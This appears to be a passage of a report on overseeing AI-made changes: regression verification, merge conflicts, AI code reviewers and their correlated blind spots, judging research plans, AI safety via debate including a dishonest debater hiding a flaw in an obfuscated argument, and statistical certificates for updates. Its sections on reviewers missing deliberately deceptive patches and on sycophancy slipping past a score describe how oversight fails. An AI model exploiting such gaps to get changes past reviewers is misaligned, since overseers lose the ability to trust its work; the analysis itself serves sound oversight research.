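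| Image classifier | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | 2% random change | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

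With 10% changes, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. This wastes time but doesn't make the result less reliable, since IVAN still checks every case on the new network. Reuse is riskier in test selection, where a wrong guess about what changed means a test doesn't run.

Pruning, which removes neurons or connections, can make the old tree unusable. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) instead saves small combinations of neuron states that were enough to rule out a violation in the old network. If a combination still rules out a violation in the new network, the tool can skip every case that contains it. On average, this made verification about 14 times as fast for rounded networks and nine times as fast for pruned ones, though it made verification much slower in three of the pruned cases. The comparison was with a basic solver that Li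 and Li built, so these figures don't show that MUC-G4 is faster than IVAN.

A verifier can also reuse work when it runs several related checks on one network, for example to find the largest change to an image that the network tolerates. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from this reuse.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) apply regression verification to neural networks and try to prove that a pruned network behaves like the original. Most robustness proofs cover only inputs near particular images. Teuber and colleagues propose a form of equivalence that takes the network's confidence into account and can cover large parts of the input space.

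These methods can help an overseer who maintains a small network with a precise specification, such as one for avoiding aircraft collisions. They are of little use for large language models, which are far too big for verification tools and so have no earlier proof to reuse.

### Changes that are safe only on their own

Checking each change against an already certified version can go wrong when several people or AI agents work at once. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example based on Jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. A function that cleaned up text made two calls to another function that tidied the spaces. Two developers independently noticed that one call was unnecessary, and each removed a different one. The edits were on separate lines, so the merge tool combined them without reporting a conflict, and the resulting program no longer tidied the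 spaces.

Each change was correct on its own. With *B* as the original program and *a* and *b* as the changes, *B* + *a* and *B* + *b* both behave like *B*, but *B* + *a* + *b* does not. Regression verification against *B* could correctly certify each change separately, and the merged program would still be wrong.

Conflicts can also arise between changes to different functions. In an example from *DeltaImpactFinder* (2015), one developer adds a filter to the function that logs a single message. Another developer rewrites the function that logs several messages, so that it no longer calls the first function. The merge tool reports no conflict, but messages logged in bulk now bypass the filter. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (2020) describes a conflict of this kind that even SafeMerge, a tool that verifies merges, does not report.

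The obvious remedy is to certify *b* against *B* + *a*, the program it will join, so that the check shows the last call is about to disappear. But each change then has to wait for the one before it. With Amazon's start-up time and median proof time, a check takes about seven and a half minutes, so checking 100 changes in a row would take over 12 hours. A team can save time by merging all 100 in a trial copy and checking the result once. If that check fails, the team can check the first 50 changes, then the first 25 or 75, depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Finding the change that introduced the fault takes about seven more checks, provided that no later change hides it.

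This works only if the check covers the place where the changes interact. In the function that trims a box, the fix to the height passed because no code read the height. Another developer, working from the old version, could add a function that reads the height and subtracts the margin still included in it. Each change works on its own, but together they subtract the margin twice, and a check that compares only the width still passes.

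A fault caused by two changes interacting can also lie beyond the bound. Suppose the message program started with a 50-slot buffer and always emptied it after eight messages. One developer cuts the buffer to 11 slots to save memory, which is safe because it never holds more than eight messages. Another lets 40 messages build up before the program has to send them, which is safe with 50 slots. Together, the changes bring back the fault in which the twelfth message has no slot. A bounded check of the merged program with *k* = 10 would pass it.

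Small permitted differences can also add up. If each new version may take 1% longer to run than the last, the program can take 2.7 times as long after 100 versions, even though every version passed. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor would catch this.

An overseer can limit all these risks by running the quick check on every change and a fuller one less often. With NameRTS's average saving, testing 100 changes is equivalent to about 54 complete test runs. Adding one complete run at the end of the day raises the total to about 55, compared with 100 if every change got a complete run. The complete run can catch faults that the selection missed, including some that arise only from a combination of changes. But by then the faulty code may have been in the main version for most of a day, and other changes may already depend on it.

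## AI reviewers for code and for plans

Proofs, bounded checks and tests cover only what somebody has written down. An AI reviewer is a language model instructed to look for faults in a change. Like a human reviewer, it can also object to something nobody thought to specify. A review takes about a minute and costs a few cents, so an overseer can afford one for every change. The overseer can spend more by letting the model reason for longer or by adding reviewers.

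### What more effort buys

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on the 90 AI-written Django fixes whose labels had needed heavy correction. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, so an overseer who relied on those tests would have accepted every one. By the corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

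Each model reviewed each fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, writes and uses tools before it answers. The reviewer had the bug report and the Django code with the fix applied, and it could run commands and write its own tests. It had no access to the internet, the official fix or the stricter tests used to label the fixes. It was told to reject a fix only for an unmet requirement or a functional fault that mattered, not for style.

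| Model | Effort | Wrong fixes accepted (of 55) | Correct fixes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (largest) | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 (smallest) | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
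| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong fixes that it accepted at low effort, and missed one that it caught at low effort. Shen and colleagues preregistered the Opus part of the study, publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before the first review. They also predicted that medium effort would be nearly as accurate as high effort and at least 30% cheaper. It was nearly as accurate, but only 20% cheaper. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory, because the team chose the hypotheses for those models after seeing the data.

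Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost 41 cents for each additional wrong fix caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. For Haiku, going from medium to high cost about five cents per additional catch. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $2.30 pays for less than a minute and a half of the engineer's reading time, so an overseer has little reason to save money by lowering the effort setting. But extra effort soon stops helping, at least for Opus, and at every setting the reviewers still accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes.

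The low false rejection rates at low effort are less impressive than they look, because Opus accepted 18 fixes at that setting without any recorded reasoning, and 12 of them happened to be correct.

Suppose an organization receives 100 changes a day, ten of them defective, and Opus performs as it did in this experiment. At high effort, the reviews cost about $12 a day. Opus rejects about 11 changes, roughly half of them defective, and about 5% of the changes it accepts are defective, compared with 10% of all changes submitted. Its approval is therefore too weak to certify a change. But if human reviewers have time for 13 careful checks a day, they can examine every change Opus rejects, find five or six defects, and approve the sound changes it rejected by mistake. If they checked 13 changes at random instead, they would find one or two defects.

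### How far the disputed labels matter

The 45% may be too high, because some of the 55 "wrong" fixes may be acceptable. For most of them, the only evidence of an error is a failed test from SWE-ABS, a stricter test collection derived from the official fixes. The label correction had removed only the clearest cases in which a test demanded more than the bug report did. Shen and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 judge whether the bug report required the behavior checked by each remaining failed test.

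| Does the bug report require the tested behavior? | Wrong fixes | Accepted by Opus at low effort | Accepted by Opus at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| No test fails (a person or model found the fault by reading) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without the 32 fixes in the third row, Opus accepted 13 of 23 wrong fixes (57%) at low effort and 8 of 23 (35%) at high effort. That sample is too small to rule out that effort made no difference. Where the bug report clearly required the behavior, Opus at high effort accepted only one of six wrong fixes, but six is far too few to establish a rate.

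This second classification has its own weakness, because Opus judged the requirements as well as the fixes and no person checked its answers. If Opus overlooks something a bug report implies when reviewing a fix, it may well overlook the same thing when classifying the test.

Opus's comments described the fault that the stricter test checks for in 14 of the 25 wrong fixes it accepted at high effort. If an overseer had treated those 14 as rejections, false acceptances would have fallen to 11 of 55, or 20%. Shen and colleagues did not count how often Opus raised similar concerns about correct fixes before accepting them, so the number of correct fixes this rule would reject is unknown.

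Opus also seems to have seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only a bug report, it reproduced about two-thirds of the official fix's changed lines, not counting lines that appeared in the report. At high effort, it accepted more of the wrong fixes when it could recall the whole official fix (57%) than when it could recall only part (31%). It may have accepted wrong fixes because they closely resembled the one it remembered, or those bugs may have been harder to review. Either way, the rates could differ for private code that no model has seen.

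All of the fixes were honest attempts. Shen and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI judge had to detect security patches that were designed to deceive it, and its average accuracy was only 55.4%. (Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts every change through an AI review, so a result this unfavorable to such reviews is at least not self-serving.)

### Automated reviewers on GitHub

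An experiment with known labels can measure what a reviewer misses, while records from real projects show what developers do with automated reviews. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests by AI coding agents, each with at least one review comment. One vendor had reported that 80% of pull requests get no human comments once a team turns on AI review, and the study aimed to find out how pull requests without human comments fare.

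Automated reviewers working alone left comments but never formally approved a change or requested revisions. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compared the 2,456 pull requests whose reviews consisted only of comments.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Mostly automated reviewers | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
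| Equal numbers of both | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers can't replace people. The merge rates don't really establish this, because a reviewer who finds more faults will also lower the merge rate, and a pull request that no person comments on may be one that nobody wanted.

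They blame part of the difference on noise. They examined 98 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on and that developers then closed without merging. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments concerned anything important, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. But they did not calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, which may have had just as many trivial comments. The most frequent commenter was GitHub Advanced Security, which mainly posts alerts from a conventional code scanner, so some of this noise is weak evidence about language models.

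A better sign of noise comes from an earlier analysis they cite, in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones. Poor comments use up the time the AI reviewer was supposed to save. If one comment in ten is worth acting on and each comment takes two minutes to assess, finding a useful one takes an average of 20 minutes, almost half the time of a careful 45-minute check.

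### Why several reviewers help less than expected

Since a review costs so little, an overseer might use several reviewers and accept a change only if they all accept it. Running the same model again is unlikely to help much. Opus reviewed 20 of the Django fixes a second time at high effort and didn't change any of its verdicts.

Suppose instead that an overseer uses three different reviewers, each of which accepts 45% of wrong changes. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong change with probability 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 9%. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third reviews add nothing and the probability stays at 45%.

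Making reviewers more independent also increases the share of sound changes that at least one of them rejects. If each of three reviewers rejects 2 of every 35 sound changes, that share is about 16% when their errors are independent and about 6% when they share all their errors.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. In a simple model, all the reviewers respond identically to a fraction *c* of wrong changes and independently to the rest. The number *c* is then also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. If each reviewer accepts a wrong change with probability *p*, the probability that all *m* of them accept it is

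*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ᵐ.

With *p* = 0.45, this gives:

| Correlation *c* | Wrong changes that three reviewers all accept | Wrong changes that nine reviewers all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.39 | 23% | 18% |
| 0.57 | 30% | 26% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |

The figure never falls below *cp*, however many reviewers the overseer adds. At a correlation of 0.39, the six extra reviewers in the last column reduce false acceptances by only five or six percentage points.

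The correlation of about 0.57 between the two models' errors comes from the Django experiment. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong fixes, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both accepted 21 of the same fixes, compared with about 13 if their errors had been independent. The disputed labels probably inflate the correlation, because an acceptable fix labeled as wrong counts as a shared mistake when both models accept it.

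Even so, the second reviewer was worth having. Together the two reviews cost about 10 cents and let through 21 wrong fixes, while one Opus review at high effort cost 12 cents and let through 25. The pair rejected four to six correct fixes, while the single Opus review rejected two. This comparison uses one favorable pair chosen after the results were known, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

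The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

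where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy on any dataset. People often disagree on these questions too, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

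Other subjects give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models that made mistakes at random would match a third of the time. The rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it was higher among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.65 by the measures least sensitive to extreme values, and there was no clear difference between pairs from the same model family and other pairs. Using reviewers from different companies therefore seems to provide less independence than one would hope.

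A majority vote of models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

Of these measurements, only the Django figures concern code review. Still, the measurements make it plausible that an AI reviewer shares blind spots with an AI proposer, as Catalini and colleagues assumed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* also cites a finding that AI-written tests mirrored the error patterns of the model that wrote them. An overseer who can add one more check may therefore gain more from a different kind than from another language model. For instance, Philipp's FrodoKEM code passed every proof and then failed an ordinary test.

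### Judging plans

A reviewer can test code by running it, but there is no such test for a research plan, and often nobody learns whether the plan was good until someone has spent months carrying it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether AI models can still tell better plans from worse ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

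Baig and colleagues report that the models scored from about 41% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Scores given by other researchers agreed with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time.

Only Fable 5 improved consistently with extra computation. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. With 92 pairs, though, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

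Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI had therefore not obviously carried over to this task.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

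The human figure needs to be read as carefully as the models'. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and 77% only when those were further limited to pairs with a clear gap in scores. It was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. All these figures measure agreement among researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

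Expert judgment also took a lot of time. Each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. With four researchers for each of the 135 proposals, that came to 90 hours, or about an hour for each pair in the benchmark. Even ten minutes per researcher on each proposal may be too little. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, noting that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web.

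Larger collections of plans can reduce the margin of error but don't establish which plans are good. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores, so its standard is still expert opinion.

### Debate and the disputed step

When two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and rechecking the whole change would use up the time the reviewers were meant to save. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a faster method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. This gives each system a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge has to examine only the point that decides their dispute.

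Suppose system A claims that a 1,000-step plan for moving a company's database will lose no data, and system B disagrees. Checking each step takes five minutes, so checking them all would take over 83 hours. Instead, the judge asks A what the data will look like after step 500. If B accepts A's answer, the disputed error must come later. Otherwise, it must come earlier. The judge then asks about the middle of the remaining steps, and keeps halving them this way. After ten questions only one step is left, which takes five minutes to check.

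If A is wrong and B knows the true state at each point, B can always direct the judge toward the error. If A is right, A can answer every question truthfully and the final step will pass.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyzes how much work such debates require. It covers questions that a person could in principle settle by following a procedure of *T* steps, some of which call for human judgment. In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need exponentially many computing steps. In this version, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, roughly as *T* log *T*, and the judge supplies only a fixed number of human judgments however long the procedure is. "Doubly efficient" refers to these two reductions in work. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has vastly more computing power.

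Debate can also work when human judgments vary at random. The number of judgments needed then depends on how sensitive the final answer is to them, which is measured by a number *K*. A small shift *d* in the probability of each judgment shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *Kd*. The number of human judgments grows roughly with the square of *K*, because estimating a probability to within 1/*K* takes about *K*² samples. Debating a plan therefore takes many more human judgments when its success depends on many finely balanced ones.

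These theorems assume that the debaters play well, and training may not produce debaters who do. They also assume the question breaks down into steps a person can judge correctly. The disagreements among the TASTE researchers show where that assumption is doubtful. About 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a debater could settle by pointing to the relevant sentence. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Even if a debate narrowed those disputes to a single step, the judge would still not know who was right.

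### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the database example, both systems followed the same procedure, so B could compare A's account with its own. But often A chooses how to break up the argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*, pointed out that A can then offer a long argument that contains an error without either debater knowing where it is.

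For example, suppose A claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime. B can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A then argues that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. B knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. A splits the chosen half in the same way. After 20 rounds, B's chance of having guessed right every time is about one in a million, and the search is still far from finished.

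A judge can examine steps of a flawed argument and find that each one holds up. Accepting the argument would be a false acceptance. But if the judge rejects every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, it will also reject complicated but sound arguments from honest proposers.

In this example, doubly-efficient debate would avoid the problem by requiring both debaters to use the quick test, which B can also run. This works only when the overseer knows of a suitable procedure in advance. For a novel research plan, the proposer usually has to supply the argument.

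Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a more general reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller claims, but B, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to identify the false one. A must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, B could say that each half of the range has an even chance of containing a factor. To show that this is wrong, A would need to know something about where the factors are. The original trick relied on A not knowing where the flaw was, and without that knowledge A cannot exploit B's uncertainty.

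The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under an assumption of *stability*. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The argument about prime numbers fails this condition once the range is split many times, because each piece then has only a tiny chance of containing a factor, and small errors across all the pieces add up.

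Many arguments for safety depend on every one of a large number of steps succeeding. Suppose a plan is safe only if none of 1,000 independent steps goes wrong. If each step is certain to succeed, the plan is certain to be safe, but if each has a 99.9% chance of success, the plan has only a 37% chance of being safe. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in every estimate can therefore reverse the conclusion. A proposer could make the argument less sensitive to such errors by adding safeguards that contain a failure at any one step, which would make the plan both safer and easier to certify by debate.

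Experiments have mostly tested a simpler form of debate, in which two sides argue for a few rounds before a judge decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested people on questions about long stories that they could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had the text, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with neither the text nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

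In both experiments, the debaters knew something the judge did not, and they could quote the text as evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics and coding questions. Debate still beat a single adviser on these tasks, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. All of these experiments used models much weaker than current ones. Debate helped most clearly when the judge lacked information, whereas an overseer of code can usually see the whole change but lacks the time to read it.

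## Statistical certificates for model updates

The strictest way to approve a new version of an AI system is to require a proof that it will do better than the old one. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) set out in *Gödel Machines*, rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. One part of the program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs about possible rewrites of the whole program, including the search itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximize, and they must show that rewriting the code now gives a higher expected reward than leaving it alone.

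If the program leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must also show that it isn't worth waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the program makes is the best choice open to it, provided the axioms are consistent. But the program must ignore every improvement it can't prove.

Some improvements would be easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of part of the proof search. Improvements to trained models are much harder to prove, because the models are large and nobody knows how to write axioms about what users will ask a chatbot and which answers are good. Companies therefore test new versions on a sample of tasks, where a version can do well by luck.

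### An allowance for mistakes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance that luck ever fools the overseer. The overseer first chooses a total error allowance *δ*, such as 0.05. This is the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. Each attempt to approve an update then goes as follows:

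1. The proposer produces candidates in any way it likes, and selects one.
2. The overseer freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the method of drawing test tasks.
3. Before seeing any results, the overseer reserves part of the allowance, *α*ₖ, for this attempt, where *k* is the attempt's number.
4. Both versions do the same freshly drawn tasks, and the overseer records the difference between their scores on each.
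5. The candidate replaces the current version only if the results pass a test that a non-improvement would pass with probability at most *α*ₖ. The attempt uses up its share of the allowance whether or not the candidate passes.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every update the overseer ever accepts really improves the average score. To prove it, let *F*ₖ be the event that candidate *k* is not an improvement and the overseer accepts it anyway. Step 5 ensures that *F*ₖ has probability at most *α*ₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

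P(*F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃ or …) ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + … ≤ *δ*.

The attempts don't have to be independent of each other. This matters because each accepted version affects what the proposer tries next.

One way to divide the allowance *δ* is to give attempt *k* a share of *α*ₖ = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which equals *δ*/*k* − *δ*/(*k* + 1). Successive terms cancel when the shares are added, so the total never exceeds *δ*, however many attempts are made. With *δ* = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. If every attempt got 0.05 instead, the chance of approving at least one of 100 useless candidates could be 99.4%.

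The certificate covers only the chosen score and the chosen source of tasks. A valid certificate would not have prevented OpenAI's sycophancy problem if the score had left out sycophancy. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues drew random images from the same fixed pool for each attempt. New random draws keep the test valid for accuracy on that pool, but a proposer that has learned the pool could improve only there. The proposer must also be unable to change the scoring code or the record of how much allowance is left.

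### How many tests an improvement needs

Suppose each version gets a score between 0 and 1 on every task. A simple test accepts the candidate if its average gain over *n* tasks exceeds √(2 log(1/*α*)/*n*). Wu and colleagues show that this test will accept a real improvement with probability at least 1 − *β* if

*n* > (2/*μ*²)(√log(1/*α*) + √log(1/*β*))².

- *n* is the number of paired tests, in each of which both versions do the same task.
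- *μ* is the candidate's true average gain, so a gain of 5 percentage points is 0.05.
- *α* is the share of the error allowance reserved for this attempt.
- *β* is the acceptable probability of rejecting an improvement of size *μ*.
- log is the natural logarithm.

If the total allowance is 0.05, divided as above, and *β* = 0.2, the first update is tested at *α* = 0.025. For an update that gains 5 points, the formula then gives about 8,100 paired tests, and the candidate passes if its measured gain is above roughly 3 points.

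| Attempt | *α* | Tests for a 5-point gain | Tests for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 8,100 | 203,000 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 327,000 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 18,200 | 454,000 |

The number of tests needed to certify an update depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier attempts. A gain one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many tests, while the hundredth attempt needs only a little over twice as many as the first. A budget of 100,000 paired tests would cover eight successive attempts at 5-point gains, but less than half of one attempt at a 1-point gain. Small improvements are therefore the first to go uncertified. This is a loss, since 20 one-point updates may be worth more than one five-point update.

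The formula gives a sufficient number of tests for this statistical method, but other methods can need far fewer. When each answer is simply right or wrong, an exact binomial test uses only the tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions disagree this way on 10% of tasks, then under a standard approximation a first update with a 1-point gain would need roughly 8,000 paired tests instead of 203,000. Small updates often change few answers, so an overseer should choose the statistical method carefully before concluding that a certificate would take too many tests. For a fixed rate of disagreement, though, halving the gain still quadruples the number of tests needed.

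### Errors, retained gains and cost

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that estimates integrals, where they could calculate exactly how good each version was. In each of 2,000 runs, they considered 40 changes to the program's settings. The score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved to within a set tolerance.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a false acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Paired tests per run |
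|---|---|---|---|
| Better on eight sampled problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also passes its own test at 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test under a shared allowance of 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Proper testing eliminated the observed errors, but it took about nine times as many paired tests and raised the final score by only two points. Separate tests at 0.05 did just as well here as tests with a shared allowance. With a stricter tolerance, even the quick check on eight problems produced no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

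They then simulated updates with known effects, of which some helped, some did nothing and some did harm. This time the shared allowance did reduce errors:

| Largest gain on offer | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Improvements accepted per run | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Separate tests | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Shared allowance | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | Separate tests | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 |
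| 0.10 | Shared allowance | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 |

When the gains were small, the shared allowance missed about three-quarters of the improvements that separate tests would have accepted. It prevented almost no harm, because nearly all the extra false acceptances under separate tests were updates that did nothing, and a harmful update was accepted in at most one run out of 2,000. An overseer who can tolerate an occasional useless update might reasonably prefer separate tests, at least for a series as short as these 40 rounds.

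A better statistical test would recover only some of the lost improvements. Each attempt could use at most 512 paired tests after the initial check. For a gain of 0.10 on the tenth attempt, the statistical test Wu and colleagues used would accept the update 4.6% of the time, and no statistical test with the same data and allowance could exceed 14.6%.

Finally, they applied the method to an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from the pool and passed easily. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but on fresh draws it corrected 401 of the current version's errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the overseer's rule rejected it. On a separate set of images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better. This single run of two decisions shows that the procedure works in practice but gives little evidence about its error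 rate.

Software agents are harder to certify because people usually test them on few tasks. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built an agent system that includes a version of Wu and colleagues' test, but left that test out of the live software experiments because it took too long. In the best of those experiments, the system's other additions raised the number of solved tasks from 29 to 34 out of 52. Even if the new version solved every task the old one did, the exact test would give a p-value of 3.1%, above the 2.5% limit for a first attempt.

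### Gradual decline through small concessions

Some updates should not have to be strict improvements. A company may want a cheaper version that is about as accurate as the current one, and no amount of testing will show that it is more accurate. The usual standard for such updates is "no worse than before", within a small margin, but the small losses this allows can add up over many updates.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. US regulators were then considering letting manufacturers update such software without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues scored each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update had to be better on one measure and at most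 five points worse on the other.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looked like an acceptable trade, but two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. When the rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, average sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. When the rule required each proposal to be acceptable against every previously approved version, sensitivity stayed at about 77.8%.

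If proposals are compared only with the original version, later versions can lose everything gained since. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Sensitivity ended at 74.9% under the rule that used only the original for comparison, and at 79.9% under the rule that used all approved versions.

The stricter rule also limits the number of bad approvals, using an error allowance much like Wu and colleagues'. But if the allowance must last forever, less and less remains for each test, and eventually almost nothing passes. Feng and colleagues avoid this by returning each test's share after about 15 rounds. The rule then limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over any period of that length, which could still mean roughly one bad approval every 75 rounds. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple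 of years, with automatic approvals in between.

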